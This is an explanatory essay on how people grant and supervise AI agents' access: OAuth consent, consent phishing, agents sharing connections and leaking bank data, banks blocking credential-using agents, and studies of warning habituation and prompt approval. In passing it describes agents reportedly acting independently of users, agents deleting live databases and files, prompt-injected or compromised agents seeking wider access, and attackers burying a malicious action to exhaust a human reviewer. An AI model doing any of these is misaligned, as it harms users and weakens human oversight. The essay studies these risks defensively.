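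When participants looked through their own lists, they worried most about services seeing personal details such as their email address. They worried less about apps that could access their calendars, mail or stored files, even though these apps could learn much more. Balash and colleagues think this is partly because people extend their trust in Google to the apps connected to it. People may also reason that a calendar app obviously needs the calendar. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the app needs the whole calendar, or still needs it two years later.

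### Attacks through a genuine screen

In consent phishing, an attacker creates an app and persuades someone to approve it on a real consent screen. Ordinary phishing uses a fake login page to steal a password, so people can protect themselves by checking the web address. That check doesn't help against consent phishing because the address and login are real. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't help either, because the victim completes it herself. The attacker never needs her password, and on some services changing it does not end the app's access.

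Google's Threat Intelligence Group documented a campaign of this kind in *The Cost of a Call* (2025). The attackers telephoned employees, pretended to be from IT support, and guided them to the page where Salesforce customers connect apps. There the employees approved what looked like Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving large amounts of data, but was a version the attackers controlled. This let the attackers export company records. Google later disclosed that similar activity had reached one of its own Salesforce systems, which held contact details for small and medium-sized businesses. The consent screen worked as designed each time, since an authorised employee had given approval.

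AI agents probably make malicious OAuth requests harder to recognise. Someone who has connected five agents this year is used to unfamiliar products asking to read mail and manage files, so a malicious request for the same scopes would not stand out.

### Connecting an agent through MCP

When an agent reaches an account through MCP, a program called an MCP server offers the tools and can require OAuth if they involve private data. The agent's software contacts the server without a token, and the server refuses the request and directs the software to where the user can authorise access. The lecturer then sees a consent screen much like the one for her mail. The specification requires each token to be meant for one server and forbids servers from passing it to another service, so a token for her calendar server shouldn't open anything else.

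These rules control where a token works, but whoever runs the server decides how broad the token's scopes are. A server that offers a single scope called "full access" can still follow the specification.

The November 2025 version of the specification also describes how an agent can request scopes step by step. Suppose the lecturer first grants only permission to read her calendar. When the agent later tries to email the organisers, the server replies with an error naming the scope the token lacks. The agent's software then takes her back to a consent screen to request it. If the trip never requires an email, she never grants permission to send one. She also sees the request when she can tell what prompted it, which was the main advantage of phone prompts shown at the moment of use.

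Requesting access in steps still has weaknesses. Under the specification, if the server does not specify which scopes it needs, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but whether it does depends on the person who wrote it. More steps also mean more interruptions. Unless earlier grants expire, the agent keeps all the access that past tasks required. After a year of trips, references and expense claims, the lecturer's agent might hold the same scopes as if she had accepted the long list on the first day. An agent controlled by hostile text could also trigger a request for more access, and the consent screen would still be genuine.

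### Several agents, one set of connections

Consent screens describe one connection at a time. When several of a user's agents share their connections, the combination may allow actions that no single screen described.

Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI released in August 2026, lets a user create a team of agents called Bots. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), Bots sign in to the user's existing tools and "share a computer of their own in the cloud". Connecting an account is easy. In *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, McAteer (2026) describes finding the plugin for X, clicking it and signing in as he would to any website. He also connected his work account at Freshdesk, a customer support service, so a Bot could check for new support requests every fifteen minutes.

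In October 2026, after Shane Mac, the chief executive of a technology company, connected his bank account, his balances and spending appeared in his company's Slack chat. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. Mac evidently wanted an agent to see his finances, and a company agent has good reason to post in Slack, but he had no reason to want one agent to do both.

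Access grows quickly when agents share their connections. Suppose a user has four agents and connects one to a bank, one to a mailbox, one to a calendar and one to Slack. If the agents are separate, there are four pairs of an agent and an account it can use. If they share all their connections, there are sixteen, although the user has still seen only four consent screens. Sharing also creates more ways to leak data. An agent can carry data from the bank to Slack only if it can read one and post to the other, which none of the separate agents can do. If sharing lets every agent read and write in all four accounts, each agent has twelve routes from one account to another (4 × 3).

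Ancell's article includes the remark that Mac should have read the fine print. This is partly fair, because SpaceXAI did state in its launch announcement that Bots share a computer. But a bank's screen can't warn a customer about a Slack connection that he set up elsewhere, and SpaceXAI's own description of the product can give the opposite impression. In an account of the design, SpaceXAI lists connectors and permissions among the many concepts that AI products have accumulated, and argues that showing each one separately asks users to understand more than they need to. It settled on five concepts instead, the first being Bots "with their own identity, memory, runtime, and tools", which a reader could easily take to mean that the Bots are kept apart. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, makes this mistake in a guide that states that every Grok Bot agent runs on its own virtual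 machine, so a customer in a hurry can certainly make it too.

Other products limit access more narrowly. In AWS documentation for connecting an agent to Slack, each connection covers one channel, and the agent can post only there. This would confine a leak like Mac's to a single channel, though the whole company might read that channel. According to Slash's *How to Connect Twin to Your Slack Workspace* (2026), Twin, a finance agent, acts with the permissions of whoever is messaging it, so a junior employee cannot use it to gain the owner's access. But when the owner messages Twin, it has all of the owner's permissions, including any power to send transfers and issue cards.

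Connecting an account can also expose people who never saw the consent screen. Rosanna Bellini, a professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, warns that linking a joint or custodial account can reveal the finances of a spouse or child who has not agreed.

### JPMorgan's refusal

OAuth's designers wanted to spare people from having to share their passwords, but some users still skip it and give an agent their bank password. A password has no scopes, so the agent can do whatever the user can do after logging in. It also has no expiry date, and users can't revoke the agent's access without changing their own password.

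On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, because it was too risky for clients and the bank. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that it detects trying to log in with customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect banks to outside apps. CNBC reported the same day, as summarised in *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026), that an agent can still see some information, such as a balance, through a connector like Plaid, but cannot pay a bill or send money. JPMorgan gave no date for allowing agents to do more.

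The security case is strong when passwords are involved. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that many banks cannot tell whether an agent in an account is following the customer's instructions, or even whether the customer gave it access. Her sources also described agents that seemed to act independently of their users. This last claim needs some caution. The sources are anonymous, Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

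No federal law in the United States fully settles how responsibility for an agent's mistake is divided among the developer, the company deploying the agent and the user, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The article reports Dimon's view that customers who authorise an agent must bear the responsibility themselves. On that view, customers who approve a consent screen or share a password would be accepting liability as well as granting access, though few are likely to see it that way.

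JPMorgan also has money at stake. Banks profit from savings left at low rates, and an agent that can move cash could put those savings wherever they earn the most interest. The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in Britain. In *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'*, the Korean reporter 김 (2026) mentions an economist's warning that agents could cause a bank run by moving deposits all at once. That danger may be real, but it would come from agents doing what their users wanted.

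The bank's other plans give more grounds for suspicion. As Brown notes, CNBC also reported that JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, its own agent that predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money. JPMorgan also earns money from the route it recommends to outsiders. Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025) reports that the bank's agreements with Plaid and other aggregators ensure that it is paid when outside apps access customer data.

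Giving an agent a bank password is still unsafe, and JPMorgan would be right to block it even if its motives were entirely commercial. JPMorgan's refusal to let outside agents act at all is harder to defend on security grounds alone. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong reports that these assistants can place trades with the user's approval but cannot make payments or withdraw money. Charles Schwab, an American broker, has stayed closer to JPMorgan's position. According to the Chinese site 金融界, in *划清界限* (2026), outside models can look up balances and research through Schwab's own MCP server but cannot transfer funds.

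Banks' restrictions may also lead people to grant too much access. If a customer wants an agent to pay her bills but the official connection only allows reading, she has a reason to give the agent her password instead, provided her bank can't yet detect this. The agent could then have far more access than it needs. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it. Read-only access would prevent an agent from emptying an account, but it would not have protected Shane Mac, because an agent only has to read a balance to post it in Slack.

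## Why people stop reading repeated warnings

People may click straight through a familiar warning because they are so used to it that they barely see it, because they are tired, or because the last hundred warnings were harmless and they have decided that reading another isn't worth their time. The click looks the same in each case, but a designer would need a different remedy for each to get people reading again.

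Habituation is specific to one stimulus, so a user's attention should return if the warning looks different or if she doesn't see it for a while. Tiredness weakens her response to everything, including warnings she has never seen, so rest should help a lot and changing the warning's appearance should help little. Reasoned neglect is a judgement that reading the warnings isn't worth the effort. Neither rest nor a new appearance would change that judgement, but she might start reading if more of the warnings turned out to be about real problems.

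| | A new appearance | A night's rest | Fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Helps | Helps in part | Helps, because the warning appears less often |
| Tiredness | Does little | Helps | Helps, because there is less to read |
| Reasoned neglect | Does little | Does little | Helps, because reading pays off more often |

Removing false alarms should help regardless of why people stop reading warnings. The reason matters more when the warnings have to stay and the designer must choose between fixes, such as a new layout or a daily limit on how many warnings a person answers.

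### How fast attention falls

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings in a brain scanner to observe habituation directly. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second viewing and kept falling with later ones. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016) reports the same advantage for polymorphic warnings in a scanner study with 25 people and in an experiment that used mouse movements as a sign of attention in 80 people on their own computers.

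A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, for three seconds every time. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while each of the others appeared in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom. The researchers also showed pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from tiredness, which would affect responses to new pictures too.

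Participants made an average of 9.1 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per picture on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each further viewing of a warning reduced the count by about 0.25, or roughly 0.75 over the four viewings. Only about 0.37 returned by the next day, around half of what was lost in a session, so the losses built up over the week. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly, but it didn't recover any better overnight.

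Someone who already knows what a warning means can respond correctly at a glance, so looking at it less isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out whether behaviour changed too, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time, and they knew they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many apps with these permissions. The 102 students who took part for long enough saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average, which is much closer to ordinary life than seeing 160 warnings in a scanner.

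For 55 of the students, the permission screen always had the same design, and the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. For the other 47, the design kept changing among 16 versions, and the share fell only from 87% to 76%. The permissions listed changed from app to app in both groups, so evidently many students had got used to the design and stopped checking the permissions.

No student came to harm from a risky app, so they may also have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, which addresses the gap between them. Changing the design prevented about two thirds of the decline (21 of 32 points). Reasoned neglect can't easily account for that, because the new designs gave students no new information about the danger. But the remaining 11-point decline could have any of the three causes, and three weeks is too short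 to know how long the advantage would last.

### Habits learned on harmless notices

People may already be used to a warning the first time they see it if it looks like something they dismiss every day. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notice showed their score, and they had to press a button to continue. Each person also received one security message. Some saw it after the first picture, before any score notices, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 notices.

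One message, a browser's request for the user's location, looked very much like the score notice. About 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after 14 notices. Acceptance of a similar-looking request to install a browser extension rose from 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that increase is weaker. Acceptance did not change significantly for two messages that looked quite different, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros. However, so few people accepted these at either point that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

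The researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. They responded no faster to the fifteenth picture than to the first, which suggests that they hadn't simply become tired or started dismissing everything. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which habits also carried over from ordinary notifications to warnings. The effect was weaker when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. According to the paper, habits can carry over even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

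Habits may also affect how people respond to requests for consent. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although social psychologists had found that politeness usually helps. People consented more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, the long text users must accept before installing a program. Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of these agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one.

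A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that some people wanted to refuse, and a button that presented the choice as voluntary made it clear that they could. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help page to separate considered answers from automatic ones, but the users' earlier habits were inferred rather than observed. Whichever explanation is right, the presentation of the request changed the answers of people who had gone out of their way to install a privacy tool.

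Software companies encourage designers to keep dialogs consistent, which makes programs easier to learn but probably also makes people more likely to stop reading the warnings. Suppose a coding agent uses the same dialog to ask permission to list the files in a folder and to delete them. A user who has approved forty requests to list files may approve a request to delete them out of habit, without reading it.

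### Tiredness and the number of prompts

The duck and the new software pictures indicate that tiredness was not the main cause in those experiments. But the participants had little time to get tired, since the Batman task took about five minutes and each scanner session less than half an hour. Someone who supervises an agent all afternoon has more time to get tired.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how tiredness would affect a person who reviews an agent's actions. Software scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has answered a set number of requests. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

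If the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests and the software sends her all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. The best setting sends her 64% of the actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. These figures are high partly because Turan chose hard cases, two thirds of which needed a person's approval. The finding that extra requests eventually make the system less safe follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires. Turan acknowledges this and suggests measuring the decline in real people.

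In the same model, an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. Suppose the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and cautious software sends 88% of harmless actions for review. The reviewer answers 44 requests before she reaches the malicious one, 19 more than her capacity, and her chance of missing it is about 38%. If the software sends only 26% of harmless actions, she has answered 13 requests by then and is still fully alert. Nobody knows whether real reviewers tire at a similar rate, but if they tire at all, a user whose agent asks about everything would be easier to attack this way.

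### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Habituation and tiredness both treat unread warnings as a human failing. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. His argument, which covers warnings as well as rules about passwords and web addresses, runs roughly as follows:

1. Following security advice takes effort, which everyone who follows it has to make every day.
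2. In a given year, only a small share of users, p, fall victim to the attack in question, and each victim loses H.
3. Advice that reduces the share of victims by Δp therefore saves the average user Δp × H a year.
4. The advice is worth following only if the effort costs the average user less than this saving.
5. For much security advice the effort costs more than the saving, and sometimes more than p × H, the entire harm from the attack.

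Users who ignore such advice are therefore better off, even if they have never worked this out. The first four steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on whether following the advice takes more effort than it saves. Herley's main example is phishing, which affected about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours clearing up, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. A user who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much as the checks would save even if they stopped every attack. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so users lost little besides time.

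Herley could find no evidence that certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity, had ever saved anyone from harm. He says almost all of them came from legitimate websites with an expired certificate or a faulty set-up, while attackers mostly avoided certificates so as not to set off a warning. He argues that security experts tend to describe the worst that could happen, whereas users respond to what happens on average, which is usually nothing.

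The same reasoning applies to an agent's prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and that reading each prompt carefully takes 10 seconds. The user then reads for about 5.6 hours for each dangerous prompt that appears. If careful reading catches 60% of dangerous prompts, she reads for about 9.3 hours per catch. At 50 prompts a day, she would spend more than eight minutes a day reading and catch a dangerous prompt about once every 67 days. If her time is worth $30 an hour, each catch costs about $280.

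The reading time per catch is t / (q × d), where t is the time per prompt, q is the share of prompts that are dangerous and d is the share of dangerous prompts that the user detects by reading. Training the user to detect every dangerous prompt would reduce the time only from 9.3 hours to 5.6. If software could instead remove 19 of every 20 prompts without removing any dangerous ones, 1 in 100 of the remaining prompts would be dangerous, and the time per catch would fall to 28 minutes. Herley similarly argues that security experts should drop instructions that no longer help and rank the rest, because users have limited effort to give.

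### When rare losses are large

A cost of $280 per catch is small compared with some of the losses an agent can cause. Suppose approving a dangerous prompt costs $50,000 on average, as it might if the agent deletes a company's live database. Reading each prompt carefully then saves $15 on average (0.6 × $50,000 / 2,000) and costs about 8 cents of the user's time. Ignoring the prompts would be a serious mistake even though 1,999 out of 2,000 are harmless. Herley is right that people should care about the average loss more than the worst case, but a few very large losses can make up most of the average.

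Experience is a poor guide to losses this rare. If 1 in 2,000 prompts is dangerous, a user has about a 37% chance of answering 2,000 of them without meeting a dangerous one. She could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the prompts are pointless. Herley makes a good case that users understood the risks of phishing and weak passwords at least as well as experts did, because millions of people had ignored the experts' advice for years without much harm. But people have not used agents for long enough to have the same kind of evidence.

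The loss may also fall on someone else. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental businesses that relied on its software stood to suffer too. A person who approves an agent's request saves ten seconds, while her employer, its customers or the people whose data she holds may bear most of the risk. Ignoring the prompt can therefore be rational for her and still be a bad decision overall. Herley's method can account for such losses because his totals are meant to cover everyone, but a user deciding for herself may not consider them. Similarly, a bank customer who will be refunded can reasonably ignore her bank's advice, but the bank has a reason to want her to follow it because it has to pay the refund.

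### Warnings that people heed

People do not ignore all repeated warnings, so a warning's design can still matter. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing. They found large differences in the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the website anyway, as the table shows.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
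|---|---|---|
| Website may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Website may be a phishing attempt | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot confirm the website's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The data come from users who had agreed to share statistics with the browser's maker, and the Firefox figure for certificate warnings comes from a test version. Even so, people heeded the great majority of warnings about malicious software and phishing. Earlier laboratory studies had found people more likely to ignore warnings, partly because participants felt safe in the lab. Akhawe and Felt report that in one of these studies, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through.

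These results fit part of Herley's argument. People mostly obeyed warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost always correct. They were much more likely to ignore certificate warnings, which were often false alarms. But accuracy can't easily explain why Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings at twice the rate of Firefox users.

Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome only one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that this was the main reason for the 37-point gap between the browsers' click-through rates. Chrome required more clicks than Firefox for the other two kinds of warning, and its users still clicked through them more often. Chrome also refused to open some important websites, such as PayPal, if their certificates failed, and the study left these cases out because users had no choice to make. Leaving them out could explain up to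 15 points of the gap.

Repetition may explain some of the remaining difference between the browsers' click-through rates. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who returned nine times to a harmless website with a faulty certificate would click through nine warnings in Chrome but only one in Firefox. This inflates Chrome's rate and gives its users more practice at ignoring the warning.

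Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that the safe choice stood out, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. The designers had mainly hoped to help people understand the danger, but they were much less successful at that. Steering people towards the safe button works well when the browser can identify which button is safe. An agent's permission prompt is harder to design this way because the right answer often depends on what the user wanted.

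Technical skill doesn't seem to protect people much either. In several of Akhawe and Felt's comparisons, people who used Linux or pre-release browser versions clicked through more warnings than other users. These people were probably more technical than average, and they may have been better at recognising false alarms, or just more confident.

### Making people look at the key fact

When the right answer depends on a detail, such as which folder an agent wants to delete, a designer can try to draw the user's attention to it. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways of doing this, which they call attractors. Some only made the important text more visible. Others briefly stopped people from taking the risky action, to give them time to look at the text.

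In two of their three experiments, participants visited a website that seemed to require new software, and the installation dialog contained clues that the software might be harmful. People who saw attractors that delayed them were significantly less likely to ignore the clues than people who saw an ordinary dialog. The third experiment tested whether the effect survived repetition. Participants answered the same dialog over and over, with an attractor drawing attention to a piece of unimportant text, until that text changed to something important. Those who had seen the delaying attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who had seen none. Still, only 14% of people recognised the change immediately, according to Vance and colleagues' review of earlier research.

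Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it could not show how much repetition had reduced their attention. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of exposure to the dialog. Without an attractor, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third with more repetition. Some attractors also lost part of their effect. The two that kept their effect made people interact with the changed text before they could continue. Similarly, an interface might make the user type a folder's name before an agent can delete it.

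These were short online tasks, and people might learn to type a folder's name as automatically as they now press "Allow". Forcing people to pay attention also takes time. Suppose it raises the share of dangerous prompts that the user catches from 60% to 90%, but each prompt takes 15 seconds instead of 10. She then catches 50% more dangerous prompts and still spends 9.3 hours reading per catch, but at 50 prompts a day, her daily reading time rises from about eight minutes to more than twelve. She might well accept the extra effort for one deletion a week. If the agent required it for every command, she would have a good reason to choose the option that stops it from asking.

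## How people decide when an AI agent asks

Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure how people respond to permission requests from AI agents, rather than inferring it from studies of phones and browsers. Most of the evidence concerns agents asking to share the user's data with a tool and coding agents asking to run a command on the user's computer.

### Deciding what data an agent may share

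Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to learn what people would let an agent share. They asked participants to help train a futuristic personal assistant, using scenarios that described requests a user might make and the tools the assistant could use. In five questions, participants picked the tools or data they thought the assistant would need. In another 20, the assistant proposed sharing certain data with a tool, and participants could agree or refuse, either just this once or permanently.

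In five of the 20 questions, the researchers added data that the task did not need. Participants first answered questions about their own privacy concerns, which tends to make people more careful. Every permission question also came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

No participant answered every request correctly by the researchers' standard. Only 3.0%, about six people, never granted too much access, and 8.9% never granted too little. Nine in ten granted too much on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw.

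People shared more about some subjects than others, as the table shows. The last column covers both yes and no answers that applied only once.

| Subject | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
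| Work | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |

Participants were most cautious about money, but they mostly showed it by choosing to be asked again next time. They let the assistant share data with a banking tool about 75% of the time, and two thirds of those approvals were for one occasion only. A prompt with just "allow" and "deny" buttons would not have recorded that caution.

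Participants were careful with sensitive data, and sometimes withheld it even when the task needed it. They withheld passport details 54.0% of the time and a child's name 65.1% of the time. They overgranted most often when data seemed harmless and had no obvious purpose. For example, they overgranted access to a "workspace name", which Slack uses to identify a company's chat, in 88.9% of cases.

Many participants noticed when the assistant requested more data than it needed. When questions included no unnecessary data, 68.0% of participants permanently refused something at least once. This rose to 78.8% for questions that did include unnecessary data, even though there were only a third as many of these questions.

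### What counts as necessary

The 3.0% figure depends on the researchers' view of what each task needed. They listed what each tool does and the data it requires, then used a language model to write requests that would call for those tools. Three of them checked the results. Participants never saw the list of required data, so they had to guess. They could reasonably guess that a Slack tool might need the name of a Slack workspace, but the researchers counted granting access to it as overgranting.

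Never overgranting is also a very strict standard. If a participant met five unnecessary items and had a 50% chance of refusing each, she would refuse all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). With ten items and a 70% chance of refusing each, the figure is also about 3% (0.7¹⁰). So although almost nobody avoided overgranting entirely, we can't conclude from the 3.0% that almost everybody was careless.

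Useful data also counts as excess under this standard if the task could be done without it. A participant who shares her hobbies to get a better film recommendation would therefore be counted as overgranting, even though she may know exactly what she is doing, lose very little, and share no more than she wants to.

However, one of the study's results holds even if the researchers' list was too strict, because they also recorded whether participants themselves thought the assistant needed the data. The table shows how often participants shared the data.

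| | Participant thought it necessary | Participant thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers judged it necessary | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| Researchers judged it unnecessary | 78.2% | 37.6% |

Participants shared 37.6% of the data that both they and the researchers considered unnecessary. Some may have changed their minds when the assistant asked for the data because they assumed it needed it. That assumption would be reasonable with a reliable assistant, but it leaves the agent to determine which data is necessary.

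When the assistant presented unnecessary data as needed and participants believed it was needed, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that many people believe an agent even when it is wrong. But some participants may have made the same mistake on their own, and it is hard to tell from the study how many did. Either way, people were about twice as likely to share unnecessary data if they thought the task required it. A prompt could therefore prevent a lot of overgranting by correcting this belief, though a compromised agent could also encourage the belief to get more access than it needs.

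No real passports or bank accounts were involved, so it is hard to say how the same people would behave at home. They might guard their own data more closely, but they might also be in a hurry and have no warning beside every question.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Most of the evidence from real use comes from coding agents, because they ask for permission so often. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

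A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention. If 1 prompt in 2,000 were dangerous and danger were the only reason to refuse, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.95% of prompts. Claude Code's users refuse far more than the remaining 0.05%, so they must have other reasons, such as the agent doing the job the wrong way. They also reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are evidently willing to say no.

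People denied about 16% of permission requests on phones, but those requests differ from an agent's. A phone prompt usually asks for lasting access on behalf of a company, while a coding agent's prompt usually asks to take one more step in a job the user has just assigned, and the user wants most of those steps. A lower denial rate for agents would therefore not show that people are more careless with them. To find out whether users read the prompts, researchers need to show them one they should refuse.

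### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to study whether people would approve a dangerous command. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts as they came up. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about their approvals.

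The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place whether a command may run. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
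|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these figures, a person who checked every command that the reviewer allows would catch 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, raising the total caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). She would also have to read all the harmless commands that the reviewer allows. If people had caught the reviewer's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16. The reviewer's misses thus seem to have been harder for people too, which makes a second check less useful.

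Letting a person overrule the reviewer could even make things worse. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. If each block had instead produced an ordinary prompt, and the testers had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only 137 dangerous commands, six fewer than they stopped without any reviewer. People would presumably take more care if the prompt showed that the reviewer had objected, but the experiment did not test this.

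The table covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the reviewer or the testers would block harmless ones, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the earlier evidence on habituation and tiredness. But people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so some of the drop may have occurred because the later group included more people who were careless from the start.

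Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, which is more worrying than their decline over the session. Repetition within a session can therefore explain only a small part of the failure. Testers may have brought the habit of approving commands from earlier work.

### How far to trust the experiment

The testers had nothing of their own to lose if they approved a command that would delete a folder created only for the study. Some may also have felt safe because they were in a study, as people did in laboratory studies of browser warnings. And because they were paid for their time, they had less reason to protect the work than someone whose job depends on it. The figure is therefore probably higher than 13.6% for people working on their own projects, but nobody has measured it.

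It also matters who the testers were, because someone who cannot understand a command can hardly be expected to block it. The text of Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption that Willison (2026) reproduces in his comment on the article calls them developers.

Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewer, and it published the result to explain why the reviewer was becoming the default, so it had a clear interest in a large gap. "Clearly dangerous" commands should also be the easiest for such a reviewer to catch. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. Even so, only an enormous bias in the choice of commands could account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

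Some evidence from real work supports this. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These users did have something to lose, but they had chosen whether to approve commands by hand, and those who did may have been doing riskier work.

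People can recognise more dangerous commands than the testers blocked. In an online game about approving an agent's commands, players missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The players knew they were looking for threats and the testers didn't, which probably explains much of the difference, although the commands and the people differed too.

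Even attentive users can lack the information they need, because some prompts leave it out. One disputed command in the game would have let the agent read a file of command-line settings, which is harmless for some people, but others keep access keys in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, describes a similar problem in which prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

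### Whether experienced users stop caring

In some respects, experienced users supervise their agents at least as closely as new users do, which we wouldn't expect if people started out careful and then stopped caring.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

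The rise in interruptions also has less flattering explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who have switched off the prompts can also object only by interrupting the agent while it works, so some interruptions may replace refusals. The share is still small, at 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

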